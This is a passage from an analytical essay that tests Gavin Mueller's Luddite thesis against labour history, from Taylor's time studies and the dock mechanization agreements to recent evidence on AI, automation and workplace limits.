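Mueller also says that Taylor's method gave management "complete mastery over the productive process", which is much harder to defend. Taylor's immediate associates reorganised nearly two hundred American businesses between 1901 and 1915, most of them factories. According to Nelson, their work caused so much controversy in a third of the factories that they never carried out time studies there. At least half of the employees were more or less onlookers. Supervisors lost much of their authority, but very few firms tried to replace the expertise of skilled workers with a management system. Most of the savings came from removing delays, improving communications and paying incentives. If Nelson is right, Mueller has believed Taylor's advertising too readily. The same evidence supports Mueller's belief in resistance, though, because opposition prevented time studies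 in many of the places where Taylor's own followers tried to introduce them.

### Watertown and the withdrawal of efficiency

The best-known revolt against the stopwatch was at the Watertown Arsenal, an Army factory in Massachusetts. Aitken recounts in *Scientific Management in Action* that in 1911 a foundry worker there refused to work while someone timed him, and a walkout followed. Nelson blames this strike and others on managers who could not resist using time study to cut costs quickly. On that account, someone who considers the stopwatch neutral could say that the workers were objecting to its misuse, but the foundry worker refused to be timed at all.

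Loeb notes that the Watertown workers, unlike the Luddites, won the legislature's support. In *An Act Making appropriations for the support of the Army* (1915), the U.S. Congress withheld the pay of any supervisor who timed a government employee's job or movements with a stopwatch or similar device. The act also barred bonuses on top of regular wages, except as rewards for useful suggestions. Congress repeated the ban in 1916.

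Congress imposed the ban even though the War Department believed the system saved money, so the case counts against the idea that the more efficient method is always adopted. It is a weaker answer to the argument from competition, because the ban covered work that the government paid for, and an arsenal doesn't go bankrupt if a rival makes gun carriages more cheaply. Private firms could still use the stopwatch. By the mid-1920s General Motors, Westinghouse and many other large companies had adopted a system sold by Harrington Emerson, a former follower of Taylor whose staff worked mostly on time studies and incentive pay.

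Workers in private industry had other ways to resist. In *Epidemic of Sabotage*, an extract from the book, Mueller (2021) says that the Industrial Workers of the World (IWW, or "Wobblies"), a militant American union, published two pamphlets on sabotage in 1913. Computer Weekly dates one of them, by the organiser Elizabeth Gurley Flynn, to 1916. Flynn defined sabotage as "the deliberate withdrawal of efficiency by a competent worker", which covers slowdowns, absenteeism and strikes as well as damage to machines. It could even mean doing better work than the employer wanted, for example by refusing to adulterate food.

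Walker C. Smith, who wrote the other pamphlet, valued sabotage mainly as training, because he thought it would build courage and solidarity as guerrilla warfare does. Flynn made the more modest claim that workers were already doing it without having a name for it. She quoted a silk worker from Paterson, New Jersey, who slipped the belt off his machine whenever his employer refused him a half-day off. Taylor likewise believed that in nineteen out of twenty workplaces people deliberately worked as slowly as they dared, but he and Flynn disagreed about whether workers were right to do so.

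The Paterson story is less helpful to Smith. A man who stops his machine to get an afternoon off gains some control over his time, but nothing in the story suggests that he acted with anyone else or felt closer to his fellow workers afterwards. Sabotage also carried risks for the union. A prosecutor used one of the pamphlets against an organiser, and the IWW withdrew both pamphlets and publicly renounced the tactic.

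The economist Thorstein Veblen adopted the Wobblies' definition of sabotage a few years later and applied it to businesses, which also restrict output when it suits them. He proposed putting engineers in charge because he expected them to care more about production than profit. That would have ended sabotage by owners, but it would have kept planning out of workers' hands, as Taylor's system did.

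### Taylor in the Soviet Union

The Soviet Union tried something close to this. Before the revolution, Lenin had attacked Taylor's system as a way of enslaving people to machines. But in *The Immediate Tasks of the Soviet Government* (1918), he called on Russia to study and teach it because, he said, it combined capitalist brutality with real scientific achievements. Aleksei Gastev, a metalworker and poet, then founded the Central Institute of Labour in Moscow, which drilled workers in standard movements. Lenin was making a version of the neutrality claim, and many socialists of the time agreed with him. Mueller, as quoted by Loeb, says they saw scientific management as "an objective way to improve productivity" and so to improve workers' lives.

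Mueller argues that Soviet scientific management imposed labour discipline at the expense of workers' autonomy. If so, the case is good evidence that a change of owner is not enough to give workers control over their work, since they still followed instructions written by somebody else after the private employer had gone. Someone could reply that the methods were still used for the same purpose, because Soviet managers also wanted more output from people who had little say. The case cannot rule this out. A better test would be a workplace where the workers themselves decided what to time and what to do with the results. They might use a stopwatch to show that a quota was impossible, which suggests that the stopwatch is more flexible than the system around it, in which one group plans and another obeys.

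The Soviet adoption of Taylor's techniques is weak evidence for technological determinism. A determinist could argue that modern industry must have required these techniques, since two hostile societies used them. But the Soviets copied them from abroad while their economy was in ruins, and the Bolsheviks argued among themselves about whether to use them.

### Braverman and his critics

Harry Braverman, an American Marxist who had trained as a coppersmith, turned the criticism of Taylor into a general theory in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). He argued that capitalism separates conception from execution. A craft worker both plans a job and does it, but under scientific management the planning moves to an office. Taylor openly wrote that planning needed one type of man and "an entirely different type to execute the work".

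Braverman's other argument is about wages, and he took it from the nineteenth-century mathematician Charles Babbage. Suppose a job takes ten hours, of which two need a skilled worker at 50 cents an hour and eight need only someone who would accept 20 cents. An employer who gives the whole job to one person must pay the skilled rate throughout, which comes to $5.00. If the employer divides the job, the skilled part costs $1.00 and the rest $1.60, or $2.60 in all. The wage bill falls by almost half, although nobody works faster or uses a new machine. Deskilling, the removal of skill and judgement from a job by dividing or mechanising it, therefore saves the employer money even when the workers are perfectly obedient.

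Mueller's account of Taylor closely resembles the first of these arguments. He may have taken it from Braverman, but the passage in Computer Weekly does not mention Braverman, and Mueller could also have found the point in Taylor. The passage does not include the wage argument. Mueller also makes workers' resistance the main subject of his study, whereas Braverman deliberately left out both their resistance and their consciousness.

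That omission drew much of the criticism. Qin and Cheon report that later writers thought Braverman had portrayed workers as too passive, and that others accused him of romanticising craft work. Friedman argued that resistance often led managers to adopt "responsible autonomy", his term for giving workers some discretion in the hope that they will use it for the firm. If employers sometimes profit by letting workers keep their skills, deskilling is one of several strategies open to them.

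The sociologist Michael Burawoy raised a different problem that affects Mueller's argument as much as Braverman's. In *Manufacturing Consent* (1979), based on his own time as a machine operator, he described how workers on piece rates made a game of beating their quotas. They competed, bent the rules and enjoyed it, and in doing so accepted the terms on which they worked. Mueller told Computer Weekly that he felt most solidarity in jobs where he and his co-workers "were all breaking the rules together". Burawoy's study suggests that small acts of rule-breaking can also make a job bearable enough to keep production running, so breaking rules together doesn't necessarily lead to resistance. The machinists at Midvale also had rules of their own, but they used them to hold output down and fought the foreman who tried to raise it.

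Paul Attewell, another sociologist, questioned the evidence for a general loss of skill in *The Deskilling Controversy* (1987). Studies of a declining craft can show what its members lost, but they miss skilled occupations that grew elsewhere, and a machine that takes over routine tasks may leave people with the harder ones. This is a fair objection to a claim about the whole economy, but a machinist whose work has moved to an office still loses skilled work, even if the programmer who now does it is highly skilled.

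### Numerical control as a test

Machine tools are a good test of these arguments because engineers had more than one way to automate them. A skilled machinist shapes metal by guiding a cutting tool. In 1952, after work for the US Air Force, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) demonstrated numerical control, in which coded instructions on a tape guide the tool. A programmer can write these instructions in an office without touching the machine.

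In *Forces of Production* (1984), the historian David Noble described record-playback, an alternative to numerical control that General Electric and other firms developed in the 1940s. A machinist made the first part by hand while the equipment recorded the movements on tape, which the machine then replayed to make copies. The system automated repetition but still needed a machinist's skill to produce each program. Noble argued that managers preferred numerical control largely because they expected it to move that skill off the shop floor. The Air Force also paid to put more than a hundred numerically controlled machines in its contractors' factories, so their early adoption didn't depend on cost.

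The choice also had technical reasons. The Air Force wanted aircraft parts with complex curved surfaces that a machinist could hardly cut by hand, and record-playback could only copy movements a machinist had made. Recordings also preserved the machinist's small errors, were awkward to edit, and tied up an expensive machine while they were being made. These objections are strong for aircraft parts but much weaker for the ordinary parts that most machine shops produced. Noble's case therefore explains why record-playback disappeared almost everywhere better than it explains why the Air Force wanted something else. He also found that managers didn't get all they had hoped for. Tapes contained mistakes and tools wore down, so firms still needed operators who knew when to intervene.

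By the late 1970s manufacturers were building small computers into machine tools, which made it practical to write or correct programs on the shop floor. Gert Hartmann, Ian Nicholas, Arndt Sorge and Malcolm Warner compared how British and West German firms used this equipment in *Computerised Machine Tools, Manpower Consequences and Skill Utilisation* (1983). British firms tended to give programming to a separate planning department, while West German firms more often involved skilled operators and foremen, and moved people and knowledge between the office and the workshop. Plant size and batch size also mattered, because frequent changes of product make it useful to have someone at the machine who can program.

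This is difficult to reconcile with technological determinism. If machines determined how work is organised, similar machines should have produced similar jobs. It is equally difficult to reconcile with a fixed law of deskilling, since West German employers were also capitalists in competitive markets and had good reason to want cheap labour. Braverman's arithmetic is still correct, but it depends on the wages in the example and on how cleanly an employer can divide the job. Where a country trains many skilled workers through apprenticeships, as West Germany did, employers can find them more easily and may save more by avoiding delays and errors than by hiring someone cheaper.

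The comparison doesn't refute Noble, because it concerns a later and more adaptable machine. The machine he studied ran on tapes prepared in a distant office, which made shop-floor programming difficult. The later one had its own computer, so operators could program it on the shop floor but didn't have to. Design can therefore favour one way of organising work and still leave employers a choice. Mueller would say that struggle decides what they choose. The West German operators may have kept programming because they and their unions were strong enough to insist on it, or because their employers found it profitable. A comparison of how firms used their machines can't easily show which.

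## Automation from the postwar docks to AI

American unions were strong enough after the Second World War to fight over new machinery, but most of their leaders preferred to bargain over what workers got for accepting it. General Motors and the United Auto Workers set the pattern in 1948 by agreeing to a yearly raise linked to rising productivity. They renewed the agreement for five years in 1950, and the company kept control of production. Mueller told Computer Weekly that employers liked this kind of deal, that workers' gains from it were uneven and short-lived, and that the new machines eventually weakened the unions that had agreed to them.

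Union members did not always go along with their leaders. Pirani notes that Mueller's chapter on these years covers the bitter miners' strikes of 1949–50 against continuous mining machines. The Marxist writer Raya Dunayevskaya thought the miners were asking "what kind of labour should man do?" as well as seeking higher wages. In a passage that Loeb quotes, Mueller writes that women and African Americans, whom the official labour movement often marginalised, led the opposition to automation.

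### The West Coast dock agreement

The clearest case of the postwar exchange is the Pacific ports, where the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union (ILWU) had unusual control over the work. Carlsson's *Mechanization on the Waterfront* describes crews of eight men doing jobs that mostly needed two to four, so half the crew drank coffee and played cards while the rest worked. Repeated strikes had also kept each sling load to 2,100 pounds. But trucks and railways were taking coastal cargo from the ships, and the union's leaders feared that the government would step in. In 1957 the leaders decided to let employers buy out the work rules, according to Keesling's *An Analysis of the West Coast Longshoring Productivity Trends* (1979).

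The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) gave employers the right to change working methods, bring in labour-saving devices and stop hiring "unnecessary men". It cut the basic crew in a ship's hold from eight to four and kept the old limit on sling loads only where the method, crew and conditions were unchanged. If the two sides couldn't agree on how many people a new method needed, employers could impose their own number until the grievance procedure settled the dispute. Except in genuine safety disputes, everyone had to keep working in the meantime, and an illegal stoppage could cost the workers' fund up to $13,650 a day.

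Employers paid $5 million a year into that fund for five and a half years, on top of $1.5 million already there, for a total of $29 million. The fund financed early retirement and other benefits, and guaranteed a minimum weekly income if machines, rather than a fall in trade, reduced the available hours. Carlsson estimates that the industry saved about $200 million over the same period, or roughly seven dollars for every dollar in the fund.

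The agreement banned "speed up" but defined it as an onerous workload on the individual, so higher output from a smaller crew didn't count. More than a third of the members voted against the agreement. Sling loads then grew so much that dockworkers called them "Bridges loads", after the union's president, Harry Bridges.

By 1963 the union was complaining that employers were getting their extra output from heavier loads instead of machines. Bridges demanded more machines, but the employers hesitated to spend the money. Arbitrators ordered them in June 1965 to supply more forklifts and winches, according to Air Freight News' *Can a book written about the 1960s negotiations offer a path* (2023). Mueller could fairly cite the heavy loads as proof that efficiency can mean harder work. But the rest of the episode complicates the case for slowing technology down, since the workers wanted the machines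 and the employers delayed.

Keesling's figures for output and pay come from the employers' association. He warns that they are rough because the mix of cargo changed.

| | 1960 | 1970 | 1977 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours worked | 23.8 million | 19.7 million | 12.0 million |
| Tons moved per hour (1960 = 100) | 100 | 240 | 561 |
| Payroll per hour worked | $4.13 | $6.94 | $15.53 |
| Payroll per ton | $4.94 | $3.46 | $3.31 |

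Consumer prices roughly doubled between 1960 and 1977. After inflation, an hour of dock work cost employers over 80 percent more at the end of that period than at the start, but it moved more than five times as much cargo. Pay therefore rose far less than productivity, although Capital & Main counts longshoremen among the few American workers whose pay has kept up with it. Employers moved nearly three times the tonnage with a slightly smaller total payroll in real terms.

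Lincoln Fairley, the union's research director during the negotiations, later defended the deal. He wrote that nobody had been laid off, and that the men had accepted the new technology both because it made the work easier and because it seemed inevitable. Figures from his book, cited in Air Freight News, show registered membership falling by 10 percent between 1960 and 1970, from 16,002 to 14,381. On the Atlantic and Gulf coasts, where a different union strongly resisted automation, it fell by 35 percent. The comparison is imperfect because growing trade with Asia and the Vietnam War brought extra cargo to the Pacific ports. The eastern union also gained from its resistance. Marc Levinson, a historian of the shipping container, writes that it secured a guaranteed annual income for members who lost hours to containers, and that a tax on containers was still funding this in New York in 2005.

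The Pacific guarantee covered only men already fully registered, and the union gave it up in 1966 in return for higher wages and larger retirement payments. Younger dockworkers had less to gain. *Mechanizing the Waterfront* (2024) concludes that the agreement set them against union officials instead of strengthening the union. In 1971 the ILWU closed the coast's ports, partly over who would handle containers and whether employers could hire their own permanent crane operators. Keesling reports that the 134-day strike won a 34.3 percent increase in wages and benefits and a guarantee of 36 hours' pay a week, but *Mechanizing the Waterfront* finds that it did little to settle who controlled the pace of mechanisation. The labour historian Salem Elzway told Fortune (2024) that control of production is still the central issue in disputes over port automation.

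Mueller is therefore right that the dockworkers gave up control and found it hard to recover. His broader claim, that such bargains undermined the unions themselves, is harder to establish. White (2026) reports that American unions represented more than 30 percent of non-agricultural workers in the 1940s and 1950s and represent less than 10 percent now. But the number of members kept growing until the late 1970s, long after the main bargains, and imports, hostile employers and labour law all contributed to the decline. The ILWU, which made the most explicit bargain, could still shut every major port on its coast eleven years later.

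### What Mueller says about AI

Mueller's fullest published remarks on AI are in his Computer Weekly interview. He probably gave it early in the boom in large language models, the systems behind chatbots, because another interview in the same series, with the computing critic Dan McQuillan, appeared in the issue of 1 August 2023. Mueller's University of Amsterdam profile lists 2025 talks called "Contesting AI" and "AI and the Automation of Everything". In October 2025, on the Marxist-Humanist Initiative podcast episode *Artificial Intelligence and Marx's View of Automation* (2025), he discussed what the models can actually do and how workers can fight them.

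Mueller told Computer Weekly that machines "restructure the work process" more than they free people from it, often in ways that make jobs worse. Language models, for example, depend on people who check and filter training data, some of whom look at horrific material for eight hours a day. He said that efficiency means getting more output from the same input, and so harder work for somebody. Next-day delivery is efficient for the customer because warehouse workers have to keep speeding up.

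Evidence from the past two years is mixed on the claim about restructuring. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) followed 802 software developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. This looks like restructuring, because the developers kept their jobs while AI took over writing much of the code. The paper's title suggests that the strain moved to the people who review it.

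The Remote Labor Index is less favourable to Mueller. It tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid for, and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for its model Claude Fable 5.2. A client who gets a finished project from an agent still has to write the brief and check the result, but doesn't need the freelancer. For projects that agents can complete to that standard, "restructuring" poorly describes what AI can do, though the index doesn't measure how many clients have stopped hiring freelancers.

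Employment figures also suggest that some work is disappearing. In November 2026 a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which Axios covered under the title *1m+ missing jobs*, found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the United States than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The 1.5 million figure assumes that the old trend would have continued, and the report names AI only as a possible cause. It attributes the gap to reduced hiring, not layoffs. The dock agreement similarly protected the men already on the register while the workforce shrank as they retired. This is a serious difficulty for a politics that starts from the shop floor, because people who were never hired can't strike over the loss of those jobs.

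None of this counts against Mueller's claim about power. Management at the software firm set the target, and employers decide whether to fill a vacancy. In *A Luddite’s Guide to the AI Economy* (Bateman and Merchant, 2026), the technology journalist Brian Merchant argues that bosses use AI as leverage to deskill and destabilise workers. He has interviewed hundreds of workers whose jobs AI has disrupted. His interviews are good evidence that this happens, but they don't show how common it is, because he sought out people AI had affected.

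Software that does a manager's job is more direct evidence. In *Nothing Is Inevitable But Class Struggle*, Minotakis and Faras argue that on delivery platforms AI has automated management before labour. An algorithm can change a courier's pay rate, zone and busy hours without explanation, and couriers can't see how it works. *Algorithmic Management in the Workplace*, a 2025 OECD survey by Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu of more than 6,000 firms in six countries, found that most firms in most of those countries already used software for some managerial tasks. Even managers worried about unclear accountability and workers' health. But such software doesn't always reduce autonomy. Minotakis and Faras cite research by Wood and Lehdonvirta, who found that people doing small online jobs had considerable freedom to choose their tasks, clients and hours.

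Mueller overstates the link between efficiency and harder work. Waterfront Action's *The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement* reports that unloading a ship of raw sugar took 6,650 hours of labour when the sugar came in sacks, and 1,000 hours once it travelled loose on conveyor belts. Workers did not have to work six times as hard to achieve this. The evidence from the docks supports the narrower claim that whoever controls the pace of work decides what happens to the time saved. Before 1960 the crews used that time to rest, but afterwards employers used it to reduce the size of crews.

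### Competition between countries

Mueller dismisses determinism as an ideology that suits company owners, and Qin and Cheon observe that policy discussions increasingly present AI at work as inevitable and benevolent. But a belief that suits the powerful can still be true, so critics also need to answer the arguments for determinism.

The political scientist Allan Dafoe gave the most careful of these reasons in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). He accepts that people choose technologies, often for political reasons, and that a close look at any one invention will show plenty of room for choice. Over long periods, however, societies compete. Those whose technology and institutions give them an economic or military advantage tend to grow or conquer others, and the rest must copy them or decline. History can then look as if technology were driving it, even though people decided every step.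 Dafoe calls this "military-economic adaptationism" and expects it to hold best where competition is intense.

This goes further than Marx's account of competition between firms, because no world government can bind every country as a state can bind every firm. A state that kept AI out of its economy and army might fall behind one that didn't.

Still, this kind of competition selects among whole societies, and it constrains particular uses of a technology much less. A country could lose a war because its enemy had better AI, but it is hard to see how it could lose one because its delivery companies had to let a human decide whom to dismiss. Dafoe's argument gives good reason to expect powerful countries to adopt AI in some form, but little reason to think that workers must accept any particular system for monitoring or replacing them. The exception would be a limit that noticeably slowed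 a country's growth. A ban on using AI to write software might do that, and employers also have the most to gain from this use.

Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* argues from precedent. A Venetian monk campaigned in vain against the printing press in the 1470s, and there were never more than a few thousand active Luddites in an industry of up to a million. The article argues that in both cases far more people stood to gain from cheaper goods than stood to lose a trade. It expects that AI that leaves fewer openings for junior lawyers will likewise lower legal fees for everyone else. Mihm (2024), in *Battle Between Dockworkers and Robots Isn't Over*, similarly thinks the dockworkers will probably lose to automation in the end.

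The article itself raises doubts. AI threatens lawyers, doctors, accountants and writers, who are a much larger share of the population than the croppers were and have far more influence over politics and the press. The period between losing old jobs and gaining new ones could also last longer this time, or never end. The article's historical claim is that very few groups have blocked a technology entirely and in the long run. Mueller would count a contract that changes who benefits from a technology as a success, even though it fails by that standard.

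### Limits on AI at work

Workers have already won some limits of this sort. The Writers Guild of America struck for 148 days in 2023, and the resulting contract barred studios from treating AI output as a writer's work when assigning credit and pay. Studios also could not require writers to use AI, and had to tell writers when material they gave them was AI-generated. They could still use AI themselves. All the major studios accepted the same terms, so none put itself at a disadvantage to the others by complying. Mueller spoke to the Writers' Guild of Great Britain about "AI and the Writer" that August, during the American strike.

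Efood, a Greek delivery company, backed down faster. In September 2021 it told 115 couriers with low performance scores to become freelancers or leave. Couriers went on strike, many customers deleted the app, and within days the company offered permanent contracts to about 2,000 people. Minotakis and Faras take the dispute as evidence that workers can influence how companies use AI. The dispute is stronger evidence that workers can win secure employment from a company that uses AI, and Minotakis and Faras themselves observe that platforms refuse to disclose their algorithms even when they make other concessions.

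The union's three-day strike on the American East Coast in October 2024 won a large raise, and the contract that members ratified the following February kept an existing ban on fully automated terminals. The European Union has legislated instead. Since February 2025, its AI Act has prohibited systems that infer employees' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. A separate directive requires a human to make any decision to suspend or dismiss a platform worker. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write that rule into national law, so it is too early to judge the results.

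The resistance that most interests Mueller is slight compared with these measures. He told Computer Weekly about people working from home who put an analogue watch under the computer mouse so that the monitoring software would register its moving hands as activity. He hopes that colleagues who discover each other doing this will start to see their work as political. Perhaps some will, but until then the software stays in place, and an employer who finds out can buy a better version.

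The Pacific docks also support Loeb's point that resistance is easiest while a machine is new and people still have the old skills. In 1960 the ports handled fewer than half a million tons of cargo in containers, and the union could sell its consent. By 1970 they handled 8.7 million tons, and the strikers of 1971 could bargain over who worked with the containers but not over whether to have them. The East Coast contract suggests a partial exception, since each new generation of equipment gives a union with enough power another chance to set terms. AI systems change quickly, so such chances may come often. The old skills are more vulnerable, because a firm that stops hiring beginners will eventually have few people who can do the work without AI.

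Supporters of limits disagree about who should set them. Brookings' *We should all be Luddites* (2025) addresses journalists, academics, policymakers and educators, and calls on governments to regulate the use of AI as they already regulate land use and environmental damage. It proposes rules on where employers may monitor workers and where AI may replace human decision-makers, and protection for workers in the industries that AI disrupts. It also says the future depends on who wields the machine, which is close to the neutrality claim that Mueller rejects. Mueller advocates a Luddism that opposes capitalism itself.

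They differ less in practice than this suggests, because Mueller also accepts piecemeal reforms. Besides the robot tax, he cites a French law that sought to protect bookshops from Amazon by barring online shops from offering free delivery on discounted books. After it passed in 2014, Amazon charged one cent for delivery. The booksellers kept campaigning, and since October 2023 a second law has imposed a minimum delivery charge of three euros on orders under 35 euros.
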